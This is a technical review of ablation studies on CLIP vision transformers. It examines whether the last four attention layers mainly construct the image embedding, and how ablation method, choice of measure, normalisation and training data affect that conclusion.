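This need not be a mistake, because an ablation can also remove variation that favoured a wrong class and so improve some predictions. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found larger gains of this kind when ablating single heads in CLIP's image encoder. Removing one head raised mean recall, a measure of how often a search returns the right match, by up to 1.2%, but that was the best result among many heads, and removing others made retrieval worse. Gandelsman and colleagues may also have run the two ablations with slightly different settings. In either case, a difference of a few tenths of a point between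 two ablations is not evidence that one component matters more than another.

Adding up the losses from smaller ablations doesn't give the loss from a larger one either. In ViT-H-14, the MLP ablation lowers accuracy by 1.65 points and the self-attention ablation by 1.06, a total of 2.71, but ablating both lowers it by only 1.66. In ViT-L-14, the combined loss is 1.38 points, while the separate losses total 2.00. A likely reason is that both ablations affect many of the same images, those where the correct class was only just ahead. If one ablation already makes the model get an image wrong, the other can't lower accuracy further on that image.

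### Keeping only the last four attention layers

For ViT-L-14, Gandelsman and colleagues report one number from a stricter test of the last four attention layers than the curve provides. They replaced all 24 MLP terms and the first 20 attention terms with averages, so only four of the 49 terms in the sum still depended on the image, apart from small effects of the final normalisation.

They then simplified these four terms. For each head, their algorithm TEXTSPAN picks a set of text descriptions whose directions in the shared space account for as much of the variation in the head's output as possible. It chose from 3,498 sentences, most written by ChatGPT. They kept only the part of each head's output that lies along the chosen directions. With 60 directions per head, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the unaltered model.

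Reducing a vector of 768 numbers to 60 directions removes very little here because each head in ViT-L-14 compresses the tokens to 64 numbers (1,024 divided by 16 heads) before it maps them back to full size. Apart from small effects of the normalisation, the head's output can vary in only 64 directions, and 60 cover nearly all of them. Gandelsman and colleagues got similar accuracy with 60 directions when they used a different pool of 28,767 sentences written for the ImageNet classes, although the larger pool did better when they allowed fewer directions per head.

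The 72.77% therefore mainly measures the accuracy left when only the last four attention layers can vary. ViT-L-14 loses 2.48 points, keeping about 97% of its accuracy. Ablating the MLP terms alone lowers accuracy by 1.13 points, so the 20 early attention layers and the reduction to 60 directions together account for roughly the remaining 1.35, though losses don't add up exactly. This agrees with the flat part of the curve for ViT-L-14 and gives a rough idea of how flat it is.

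The team ran this test on ViT-L-14. For ViT-B-16 and ViT-H-14, the evidence comes from separate ablations of the attention terms (shown in the curve) and the MLP terms (shown in the table). The combined result is hardest to predict for ViT-B-16, because it loses the most from the MLP ablation and has only eight attention layers before the last four.

Gandelsman and colleagues conclude from these results that the late attention layers "primarily" construct CLIP's image representation. This is true of the last step, writing into the class token. They acknowledge as a limitation that they studied only direct effects, and they leave the flow of information from early to deeper layers for later work.

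### Four layers, or a fixed share of the depth?

The last four layers are a third of ViT-B-16, a sixth of ViT-L-14 and an eighth of ViT-H-14. If the last four layers are the ones that matter regardless of model depth, late aggregation involves a fixed number of layers. It could instead involve a fixed share of the layers, which would mean more layers in deeper models. The table shows how many late attention layers each rule predicts.

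| Rule | ViT-B-16 (12 layers) | ViT-L-14 (24 layers) | ViT-H-14 (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always four layers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A third of the depth | 4 | 8 | 10.7 |
| A sixth of the depth | 2 | 4 | 5.3 |
| An eighth of the depth | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |

The experiment rules out a third possibility. If ViT-L-14 depended on its last eight layers, its accuracy should have dropped clearly before only four were left intact, and ViT-H-14's accuracy should have dropped even earlier.

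A fraction of one sixth is harder to exclude. At that fraction, ViT-H-14 would begin to lose accuracy with five or six layers left instead of four. But if the fifth-last layer contributes only a little, the dip could be too small to see on an axis that runs from 0 to 80%.

A rule that only the last eighth of the layers matters fits the written result for all three models, because the statement that everything before the last four layers can be ablated sets only an upper limit on how many layers are needed. The statement would also be true of a model that needed only its last two. ViT-B-16 is the best test because the rules differ most there in relative terms. Its accuracy should start to fall as soon as the ablation reaches layer 8 if the last four layers always matter, but hold until about layer 10 if only the last sixth or eighth does. Deciding between the rules would require the accuracy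 after each ablation step, and Gandelsman and colleagues give only one summary, "the last 4", for all three models.

The results slightly favour a fixed number of layers. ViT-H-14 is 2.7 times as deep as ViT-B-16, yet the same limit of four layers holds in all three models. But three models are a small sample, and they differ in more than depth. ViT-H-14 has wider tokens than ViT-B-16, more heads per layer and more patches. The last four layers contain 48 heads in ViT-B-16 and 64 in each of the other two, so it could equally be that filling the class token takes a certain number of heads, which four layers happen to provide. All three models were also trained on the same image-text collection, so the comparison can't show whether the training data affect the number.

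A cleaner test would be to train models of the same width on the same data with, say, 12, 24 and 48 layers. If the number of late layers is fixed, each model should have four, but if it is a sixth of the depth, they should have two, four and eight. Until someone does this, researchers studying the late layers of a new CLIP model would do better to repeat the ablation on it than to assume the last four layers are the right ones.

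## Could the choices made in the ablation have produced the result?

Ablation results can depend heavily on details of the method that look unimportant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied this for circuits, the small parts of a language model that researchers believe perform a particular task. Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Miller and colleagues list seven earlier studies, no two of which used the same ablation method, and found that seemingly minor changes of method often changed a circuit's score considerably.

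Gandelsman and colleagues had to make similar choices for CLIP. They ablated attention layers from the first one upward, replaced each layer's contribution with its mean over the test images, kept the final normalisation fixed and measured only accuracy.

### Ablating upward or downward

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish components that are sufficient for a behaviour from components that are necessary for it, and stress that neither property implies the other. The upward curves show that the late attention terms, together with the MLP terms, are sufficient for nearly normal accuracy. Testing whether the late attention terms are also necessary requires ablating from the last layer downward.

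Suppose an early and a late layer both write (1, 0) for images of class A and (0, 1) for images of class B, and the text vectors of the two classes are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). The classes are equally common, so each layer's mean is (0.5, 0.5).

| | Image of class A | Image of class B |
|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | (2, 0): A | (0, 2): B |
| Early layer ablated | (1.5, 0.5): A | (0.5, 1.5): B |
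| Late layer ablated | (1.5, 0.5): A | (0.5, 1.5): B |
| Both ablated | (1, 1): tie | (1, 1): tie |

If an early layer and a late layer make exactly the same contribution to the class token, the order of ablation alone determines which one appears to be responsible for the model's accuracy. A researcher who ablates layers cumulatively from the early one upward sees perfect accuracy until the late layer is also ablated, when accuracy collapses, and concludes that the late layer is responsible. A researcher who works downward concludes that the early layer is responsible.

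Heimersheim and Nanda compare duplication to an OR gate, which still gives the right output when one of its two inputs fails, whereas an AND gate needs both. CLIP would resemble an AND gate if, say, an early layer separated animals from vehicles and a late layer separated cats from dogs and cars from lorries. Ablating either layer would then lower accuracy immediately. The flat part of the upward curves rules out this arrangement for more than a few per cent of images, but it doesn't rule out duplication.

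Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the downward test on a CLIP ViT-B-16, and accuracy fell quickly to zero as they ablated the last few layers. So in that model the early terms cannot substitute for the late ones. They could still contain information about the class that is too weak to overcome a fixed lead that the averaged late terms may give to some classes. Training a simple classifier on the early terms alone would test this. The downward test would also have to be repeated on ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14.

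One can also avoid choosing an order by using Shapley values, as some researchers do. These average the effect of removing a component over all possible sets of other removed components. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that this averaging works with any replacement value. ViT-L-14's 24 attention layers have about 16.8 million subsets, but a random sample of orders would be enough, and each ablation only requires adding and subtracting stored vectors.

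Measuring the correct class's lead over a given rival requires no averaging. Again leaving aside the length of the embedding, ablating a layer changes this lead by the same amount whatever else is ablated. In the example, class A leads by 2 and each layer contributes 1, so ablating either layer alone halves the lead.

### Accuracy as the only measure

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures and advise against relying on discrete ones such as accuracy. In experiments on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure can change researchers' conclusions.

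Different measures of an ablation's effect on an image embedding can disagree. Suppose the shared space has three dimensions, which correspond to the texts "dog", "cat" and "beach", and an ablation changes the embedding of a photograph of a dog on a beach from (4, 2, 4) to (4, 3, 0).

| Measure | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class, dog or cat | dog | dog |
| Cosine with "dog" minus cosine with "cat" | 0.33 | 0.20 |
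| Cosine with "beach" | 0.67 | 0 |
| Cosine with the original embedding | 1 | 0.73 |

Accuracy doesn't change, even though the "dog" label's lead over the other labels has shrunk by 40% and someone searching a photo collection for beaches would no longer find the picture.

Accuracy also reflects only the net change in correct predictions. Ablating the MLP terms of ViT-L-14 lowers the number of correctly classified images by 565, which could mean that 565 predictions became wrong, or that 1,500 became wrong while 935 others became right. The unablated model also misclassifies 12,375 of the 50,000 images, and any of these could move from one wrong class to another without affecting accuracy. Counting the images whose predicted class changes would capture both kinds of change and requires no new run of the encoder.

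*Optimal ablation for interpretability* prefers to compare an ablated model with the original model's outputs rather than with the correct labels, partly because an ablated model that matches the labels better than the original does would score well without reproducing what the original computes. The original always scores perfectly against its own outputs, so no ablated model can score higher on that measure.

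The cosine between the original and the ablated embedding is a comparison of this kind, but it can mislead too. In the earlier two-class example, the dog image had the embedding (4.0, 3.3) and the cat image had (3.3, 4.0). Their cosine is 0.98, although they belong to different classes, because both contain the same large constant part. Ablating the late term changed the dog's embedding to (3.6, 3.7), which the model classified as a cat, yet its cosine with the original is 0.99. Subtracting the average embedding, (3.65, 3.65), from both reveals the change, because the original becomes (0.35, −0.35) and the ablated version becomes (−0.05, 0.05), which point in opposite directions.

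The gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes is probably the best measure for deciding which layers contribute to classification, because it shows drops too small to change the predicted class. Retrieval, where the model has to find the one caption that belongs to an image, tests more of the embedding because captions often mention a place, a colour or a number of objects, which class names leave out.

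Still, accuracy is a more sensitive measure on ImageNet than in a two-class example. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar, so the top two scores are often close, and a moderate loss of class information would change many predictions. The flat curves are therefore good evidence that the ablation preserves the information needed to tell these classes apart, but they don't show that it preserves the rest of the embedding's content.

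### Which images the average comes from

Gandelsman and colleagues averaged over the test images themselves, so the averages contain some information about each image. The amount is negligible, because each image contributes only 1/50,000 of the average. If the average were taken over a batch of 100 images, each would contribute 1%.

The problem can be serious in small or uneven datasets. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes a language task where the prompts differ in length. If the average is taken separately for each position, the average at the last position of the longest prompt comes from that prompt alone and so identifies it. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions. The same problem can't arise in CLIP because the ablation concerns only the class token, which every image has.

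In their 2024 paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues computed means over about 5,000 images from ImageNet's training set and measured accuracy on the validation set. They describe this set-up for ablations of the neurons' second-order effects. They also repeated the cumulative ablation of attention layers, and accuracy again depended mainly on the last few. If the repeat used the same 5,000 images, overlap between the images used for averaging and testing can't explain the result.

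A smaller sample makes the average only slightly less precise. With 5,000 independent images, the standard error of each number in the average is about 1.4% of that number's standard deviation across images, compared with about 0.4% with 50,000.

The type of image matters more. Suppose that a second image collection gives the averages $\bar{c}'_k$ instead of $\bar{c}_k$. Every ablated embedding then shifts by the same vector,

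$$s=\sum_{k\in K}\big(\bar{c}'_k-\bar{c}_k\big),$$

and the lead of class $y$ over class $j$ changes by $\langle s,\,t_y-t_j\rangle$ for all images. Such a shift favours some classes regardless of what the image shows, much as zero-ablation can.

In the earlier example, both images have the early term (2, 4), and the late terms are (3.0, 0.2) for the dog and (2.2, 1.0) for the cat. If the early layer's average in another collection is (3, 4), perhaps because that collection contains more dogs, the ablated embeddings are (6.0, 4.2) for the dog and (5.2, 5.0) for the cat. The model now classifies both images as dogs, although the ablation removed no information about either.

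ImageNet's validation set is a fairly neutral source in this respect because it has 50 images of every class. A random sample of web images would contain far more of some classes than of others.

The result may also depend on the choice of images because, as Miller and colleagues point out, mean-ablation preserves whatever is the same throughout the dataset. If an early attention layer added a signal for "this is a photograph" to the class token, that signal would be nearly the same for all ImageNet images, and ablating the layer's contribution would change almost nothing. In a mixture of photographs, sketches and scanned documents, the signal would vary, and ablating it might hurt performance. The finding therefore applies only to differences between ImageNet photographs. To test how much it depends on this choice of images, one could repeat the ablation with averages from several collections,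 and separately with a more varied set of test images.

### The fixed normalisation

Gandelsman and colleagues kept the class token's mean and standard deviation from the unablated run for the final layer normalization, although replacing terms changes both slightly.

The effect on the predicted class can be worked out. Let $x'$ be the class token with the averages inserted. Its own mean and standard deviation are $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, and the stored values are $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Write $o=P\beta$ for the constant offset that the normalisation adds to every image embedding, and $g=P\gamma$ for the direction in which the embedding moves when every entry of the token changes by the same amount. Leaving out the tiny constant $\epsilon$, the embeddings with the stored values ($F$) and with recomputed values ($R$) are

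$$F=\frac{P(\gamma\odot x')-\mu\,g}{\sigma}+o,\qquad R=\frac{P(\gamma\odot x')-\mu' g}{\sigma'}+o.$$

Solving the first equation for $P(\gamma\odot x')$ and inserting the result in the second gives

$$R=r\,(F-o)+o+\frac{\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}\,g,\qquad r=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}.$$

Recomputing the normalisation multiplies everything except the offset by $r$. It also adds a shift along $g$, because the token is centred on a different mean. Without the offset and this shift, $R$ would be a positive multiple of $F$, so the predicted class would stay the same.

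(The equations treat the averages as part of the token before normalisation. The experiment averages each term after dividing it by its own image's standard deviation, which makes a further small difference.)

The offset matters when two classes have close scores and it determines which is ahead. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by 0.1, with the image-dependent part contributing −0.5 and the offset 0.6. If ablation reduces the standard deviation by 20%, $r$ is 1.25, so the image-dependent part becomes −0.625 and the correct class falls behind by 0.025. The same rescaling increases the lead when the image-dependent part favors the correct class. If that part contributes 0.5 and the offset −0.1, the lead grows from 0.4 to 0.525.

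The fixed normalisation probably did not produce the flat curves. With this normalisation, information from the early terms could survive the ablation only through the stored mean and standard deviation. These two numbers per image can change only the embedding's scale and its position along one fixed direction, which is far too little to distinguish 1,000 classes.

Holding the normalisation fixed could still have raised or lowered accuracy somewhat, given how much this matters for single attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Neither of the two papers by Gandelsman and colleagues reports the same comparison for CLIP. It would take little compute to pass the altered class token through the encoder's own final normalisation and projection, and count how many predictions differ from those made with the stored values.

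### Optimal and resampled replacements

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways replacing a component's output can harm a model. The replacement deletes information about the input, and the effect of this deletion is what the researcher wants to measure. The replacement may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". For example, if a classifier depends entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart, then without that component's information it should give each answer a probability of one half. If it receives the component's output for the other input, it will be certain of the wrong answer.

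Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson prove that no other input-independent replacement gives a lower average loss. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage from mean-ablation and 17.7% of the damage from resampling. On this account, about two thirds of the damage from mean-ablating a typical component was not due to lost information.

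These figures probably don't carry over to CLIP's final sum. In GPT-2 the later layers process the replacement value and can react to it in complicated ways, whereas in the CLIP experiment the replacement goes straight into the embedding. Li and Janson show that the mean is itself the optimal constant when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is the squared distance to the original output. With the normalisation fixed, both conditions can hold in CLIP, because for any constant $a$

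$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c_k-a\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c_k-\bar{c}_k\rVert^2+\lVert \bar{c}_k-a\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images. The right-hand side is smallest when $a=\bar{c}_k$.

Constants chosen to minimize a classification loss could differ from the means. Only the sum of the constants enters the embedding, so optimal ablation of layers 0 to 19 in ViT-L-14 would fit a single vector of 768 numbers. This could hardly change the flat part of the curve, but it could matter at the right-hand end, where accuracy is close to zero. A fitted vector could remove the constant advantage that the means give to some classes, and the MLP terms might then classify some images correctly. The collapse in accuracy may therefore make the remaining terms seem less informative than they are.

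Resampling, which replaces a layer's term with the one from another image, is a harsher test than mean-ablation and would help when layers duplicate each other. In the example where both layers write (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B, mean-ablating the early layer leaves every answer right. But if the early term of a class A image is replaced with that of a class B image, the embedding becomes (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1), a tie. Resampling therefore shows that the early layer writes class information, even though the late layer still works.

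The existing curves show only that CLIP can do without the variation in the early attention terms. A stronger test, which the experiments of Gandelsman and colleagues don't include, would replace all attention terms before the last four with those from another image. If accuracy stayed level, the replaced terms would have too little influence on the classification to pull it towards the wrong class. All 20 replacements in ViT-L-14 should come from the same image, because terms from 20 different images would favour different classes and partly cancel out.

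*The Hydra Effect* calls resampling probably the most principled method for language models, since every inserted value is one the network really produces. This is less of an advantage in CLIP's final sum, but resampling also lets researchers control which properties of the input change by choosing the donor images. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend comparing closely matched inputs for the same reason. For CLIP, one could take donors first from the image's own class and then from other classes. If accuracy fell only with donors from other classes, the early terms would have to contain information about the class itself, not just the background or lighting.

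## Does the result hold in other CLIP vision transformers and on other tasks?

There is little direct evidence on other CLIP models. Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the cumulative ablation on one OpenAI model, and accuracy again depended on the last few attention layers. Most other work on CLIP's attention heads examines only the last four layers. On tasks other than ImageNet classification, researchers have ablated individual late heads with clear effects, but they don't report curves showing how much the early layers contribute.

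### A model trained by OpenAI

In their 2024 paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues worked mainly with OpenAI's ViT-B-32. It has 12 layers, like ViT-B-16, but its patches measure 32 by 32 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 49 patch tokens instead of 196. OpenAI trained it on its own dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, while all three models in the 2023 experiments were trained on LAION-2B.

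An appendix contains the cumulative curve for this model, but only as a plot, like the curves from 2023. The paper doesn't state the curve's values or the model's accuracy without ablation. According to the text, attention layers 9 to 11, the last three of the 12, have the largest direct effects. This agrees with the earlier result, which only set an upper limit of four layers. Layer 8 may still contribute a little.

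OpenAI's ViT-B-32 shows the same pattern as the 2023 models despite having different training data and a different patch size, so late aggregation probably doesn't depend on LAION-2B or on small patches. The appendix also has a curve for a ViT-L-14, but that model was trained on LAION data, so it adds little on this point. There seems to be no such curve for OpenAI's ViT-L-14, which is twice as deep as its ViT-B-32.

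The same three researchers ran the replication with the same method, so a flaw in that method could have affected both studies. Balasubramanian and colleagues' downward test on a CLIP ViT-B-16 is more independent, but it can't reproduce the flat part of the upward curve.

### Studies that start from the last four layers

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), including Gandelsman, cover more models than anyone else. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, they ran TEXTSPAN on the heads of the last four layers in six models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP. They labelled five heads by hand, naming what each head's descriptions had in common, such as colours or animals, and gave these to ChatGPT as examples for labelling the rest.

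They then checked by hand how many heads had at least three descriptions that fit the label. The paper reports this as a fraction, the "association score". Multiplying this score by the number of heads in the last four layers gives the counts below. DataComp is another public collection of image-text pairs.

| Model | Training data | Heads labelled | Heads that fit their label |
|---|---|---|---|
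| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 48 | 21 |
| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 48 | 7 |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 48 | 17 |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 48 | 8 |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 64 | 29 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 64 | 36 |

The counts show that models trained on other data also have late heads whose output can be described in words. They can't show that the last four layers write most of the image embedding in these models, because a head can have a clear label even if it contributes little. Dividing all of a head's outputs by 100 would nearly eliminate its effect on the embedding, but TEXTSPAN would still choose the same sentences. The team also didn't label the earlier heads, so there is nothing to compare the late ones with.

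In the table, OpenAI's ViT-B-32 has three times as many heads that fit their label as the DataComp version of the same size. If training data can change the late heads this much, it might also change how many layers write to the class token, which is a reason to test the cutoff separately in each model.

*Pruning the Paradox* (2025) extends this labelling with a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's descriptions match one concept. Like the labels, the score describes the content of a head's output but does not measure how much the embedding depends on that output.

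### Location heads and the Waterbirds test

In their 2023 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues also ablated single heads on a task other than ImageNet, classifying birds in the Waterbirds dataset as waterbirds or landbirds. Each image is a photograph of a bird pasted onto a background of land or water. Models tend to rely on the background, so they often misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background.

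The team read the TEXTSPAN descriptions of the late heads and picked out the heads concerned with places. One head in layer 22 of ViT-L-14, for example, has the descriptions "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior". They replaced the direct contribution of each of these heads with its mean. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

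| Model | No ablation | Location heads ablated | Best of five random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

The location heads beat the best of five random sets in all three models, which is a demanding comparison, but the effect is large only in ViT-L-14. In ViT-B-16, the best random set gives more than half of the same gain, and ViT-H-14 remains below the 50% expected by chance.

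*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) repeats the ablation of location heads on OpenCLIP models of the same three sizes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.3% in ViT-B-16, from 44.5% to 61.8% in ViT-L-14 and from 50.3% to 58.7% in ViT-H-14. The effect therefore has the same direction as in the 2023 paper, but its size depends on the set-up. Without ablation, ViT-H-14 scores 13 points higher than it did there, and the gain from ablation in ViT-L-14 is 17 points instead of 25.

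Ablating the location heads lowered accuracy on the harder half of CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs, by 2.2 points in ViT-B-16, 3.6 in ViT-L-14 and 1.3 in ViT-H-14. This half shows animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass, and the model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One would expect removing the heads to help here too, so they probably carry information besides location, including some that helps to tell animals apart.

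Yeo and colleagues' own method finds the heads automatically. For each image, it calculates how much each head adds to the correct class's lead over its rival. It then compares the images the model got wrong with those it got right, using only birds on the "wrong" background. Mean-ablating the heads that stand out in the misclassified images raised worst-group accuracy to 62.5%, 51.8% and 60.5% in the three models. In ViT-L-14, this was ten points lower than the accuracy from ablating the hand-picked location heads. The full method reached 71% to 75% because it also strengthens heads that help to identify the bird.

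### Gender and occupation

Yasser and colleagues audited ViT-L-14 on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. For each occupation, they used Cramér's V to measure how strongly the model's predictions depended on the person's gender. V is 0 if the predictions are distributed the same way for men and women, and 1 if predictions and gender are as closely linked as possible. They identified four heads, two in layer 21 and one each in layers 22 and 23. Mean-ablating these heads lowered the average V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy slightly, from 64.30% to 64.72%. Mean-ablating four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average over ten draws.

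The overall reduction of 5% is small, but ablating a single head had a much larger effect on some occupations. The unaltered model classified only 13.4% of female doctors as doctors and 78.2% as nurses. Ablating only head 4 of layer 23 raised the share classified as doctors to 26.3%. Ablating all four heads also reduced the model's accuracy on nurses by 5.4 points.

The comparison with random heads is less strict than it looks, because Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of the two thresholds that determine which heads count as biased and kept the one with the lowest V. They did not select the random sets this way, so some of the difference could come from the search. The result for head 4 of layer 23 is more convincing, because Yeo and colleagues found the same head in ViT-L-14 using different images, synthetic pictures of men and women at work. In the ten occupations with the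 largest gender gap, mean-ablating the heads they found reduced the average difference in accuracy between men and women from 54.7 to 43.7 points in ViT-L-14, and from 74.0 to 43.9 in ViT-B-16.

Ablating the three heads that Yasser and colleagues linked to age, by contrast, changed V only from 0.224 to 0.222. They suggest that the model may spread information about age over many heads. But they searched only layers 20 to 23, citing Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that ablating earlier layers has little effect on ImageNet classification. Some information about age might still enter the class token before layer 20, and the audit could not have detected it.

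### Why late heads can matter without the early layers being unimportant

These experiments show that late heads write information about places and gender into the image embedding, and that the model uses it. Late aggregation also requires the early layers to add little of this information directly, which ablating late heads doesn't test.

Suppose ViT-L-14 is given an image of a waterbird on land, and the bird itself gives "waterbird" a lead of 0.4 over "landbird". The land in the background reduces the lead by 0.5 through the late location heads and by 0.3 through the early layers' terms. The lead is then −0.4, so the model classifies the bird as a landbird. Mean-ablating the late heads removes the 0.5 reduction and leaves a lead of 0.1, so the classification becomes correct. Worst-group accuracy would therefore rise even though the early layers contributed more than a third of the misleading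 information.

The random heads in the gender audit can't be used to compare late layers with earlier ones either, because Yasser and colleagues drew them from the same layers as the suspected heads. That is the right way to test whether the suspected heads matter, but comparing layers would also require ablating heads from layers 0 to 19.

Yeo and colleagues come closer to comparing layers because their score is defined for every head. They report that only a few heads score above zero, which they attribute to the weaker direct effects of earlier layers. All the heads they list for ViT-H-14 are in the last four layers (28 to 31), although some of their plots for this model go back to layer 24.

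However, their score gives each image's full credit to the head with the largest contribution. ViT-L-14 has 320 heads before the last four layers. If each of them added 0.01 to the correct class's lead, together they would add 3.2, but a single late head that added 0.5 would get all the credit. The scores therefore suggest that no early head often makes the largest contribution on these tasks, but they don't measure how much the early layers contribute in total.

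### Models and tasks without a layer-by-layer test

The table shows which models have an upward cumulative curve and what researchers have done with their late heads.

| Model | Attention layers ablated from layer 0 upward | Work on late heads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B-16, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, trained on LAION-2B | ImageNet | Labels; ablation on birds, other animals and occupations |
| OpenAI ViT-B-32 | ImageNet | Labels |
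| OpenAI ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14 | None known | Labels |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B-32, trained on DataComp | None known | Labels |

There also seems to be no published curve for several newer families of CLIP models, or for CLIP models for medical scans and satellite images. The newer families include MetaCLIP, for which Meta researchers reconstructed OpenAI's data collection method; EVA-CLIP, whose image encoder is first trained in another way before it learns from captions; and Meta's Perception Encoder. EVA-CLIP would be an especially useful test because its layers may already have specialized before contrastive training begins.

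The gaps in the evidence are as wide for other tasks as for other models. There appears to be no upward curve for fine-grained classification, counting or reading text. Waterbirds uses photographs from a collection of 200 bird species, but the model only has to separate waterbirds from landbirds, so it doesn't test fine-grained classification.

The TEXTSPAN labels suggest that late heads take part in counting and reading. In ViT-L-14, Gandelsman and colleagues found a head in layer 23 with descriptions such as "Image with six subjects", and one in layer 22 with "A photo with the letter V". They labelled only the last four layers, so earlier layers may have similar heads. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) studies written words in a picture that mislead the model about what the picture shows. Its method looks for the vulnerable parts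 of the vision transformer by combining attention weights with how well a part's output matches a concept. This can identify the parts behind such errors, but it doesn't measure each layer's direct contribution to reading.

The flat part of the ImageNet curve may not appear on such tasks, because the gap between the correct text's score and the next highest score depends on which texts are compared. If the early layers' terms shift the difference between two scores by 0.01, they could reverse the answer for a photograph where "four dogs" scores only 0.005 above "five dogs", but not for one where "dog" scores 0.05 above "lorry".

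Testing other models and tasks would take little computing time. For a counting test on ViT-L-14, one would compare the embeddings of photographs with those of texts such as "four dogs" and "five dogs", before and after mean-ablating attention layers 0 to 19. The means should come from the same kind of images as the test. For example, averages from ImageNet photographs could shift all the embeddings of chest X-rays towards one diagnosis.

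## What happens in encoders trained differently or built without a class token?

Some image encoders depend less on their last few layers than CLIP does. Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated six encoders from the last layer downward. CLIP and DINOv2 lost all their accuracy once a few layers were ablated, while the accuracy of the other four, which were trained on ImageNet, declined gradually. Other encoders have no class token, so the claim about late layers needs rewording before anyone can test it on them.

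### Six encoders

| Encoder | Design | Training data | Learned from | Accuracy as the last layers are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-B-16 | Part of LAION-2B | Captions | Falls quickly to zero |
| DINOv2 | ViT-B-14 | LVD-142M | Images alone | Falls quickly to zero |
| DINO | ViT-B-16 | ImageNet | Images alone | Declines gradually |
| DeiT | ViT-B-16 | ImageNet | Labels | Declines gradually |
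| Swin Base | Attention within small windows | ImageNet | Labels | Declines gradually |
| MaxViT Small | Attention and convolution | ImageNet | Labels | Declines gradually, with little loss from the last four layers |

The first four encoders have a class token, so the sum of layer terms has the same form as in CLIP. Swin and MaxViT have no class token and average their final patch tokens instead. They also shrink the grid of tokens between groups of layers, for example by merging neighbouring patches. The automated decomposition carries each earlier layer's contribution through these merging and averaging steps, and treats each of MaxViT's convolutional blocks as a single term.

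Averaging the patch tokens changes what counts as a direct effect. Without merging steps and the final normalisation, the averaged representation of $N$ patches is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^{0}+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big([\mathrm{MSA}^{l}]_i+[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}]_i\big).$$

In Swin and MaxViT, everything an early layer writes into a patch token is part of that layer's own term. In CLIP, the same update reaches the image embedding only if a later attention layer copies it to the class token, and the decomposition counts it in the later layer's term. So we should expect early layers to have larger direct effects in Swin and MaxViT than in CLIP, even if they do the same work.

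### The downward curves

Balasubramanian and colleagues plot the ImageNet accuracy after each layer is ablated but don't list the values. The accuracy of the four encoders trained on ImageNet reached zero only after more than half of their layers had been ablated. In all six encoders, the first few layers contributed little directly.

The paper counts attention and MLP layers separately. Its 65 components in the last ten layers of DeiT are the 12 heads in each of five attention layers, plus five MLP layers. By this count, the last four layers of MaxViT would be only two attention layers and two MLP layers, so comparing them with the last four attention layers of CLIP makes the MaxViT result sound more striking than it is.

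The ablation also removes attention and MLP terms together, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues ablated them separately. This makes little difference for CLIP, because removing all the MLP terms lowers accuracy by only a few points. The gradual declines are harder to interpret. In DeiT, the early attention layers, the early MLP layers, or both might write useful class information.

### Does training on ImageNet spread information across layers?

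Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that encoders trained on ImageNet store useful features redundantly across layers. All four encoders with gradual declines were trained on ImageNet. Learning from labels can't fully explain the gradual declines, because DeiT and DINO both show them and share the ViT-B-16 design, but only DeiT learned from labels. The unusual designs of Swin and MaxViT can't fully explain them either, because DeiT and DINO have the same basic design as CLIP.

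Comparing DINO with DINOv2 gives the best evidence for the role of the data, since both learned from images alone. But DINOv2 also has smaller patches and a revised training method. The only other encoder not trained on ImageNet is CLIP, which differs from DINO in both data and objective. DINOv2 and CLIP alone aren't enough to show which of these differences matters.

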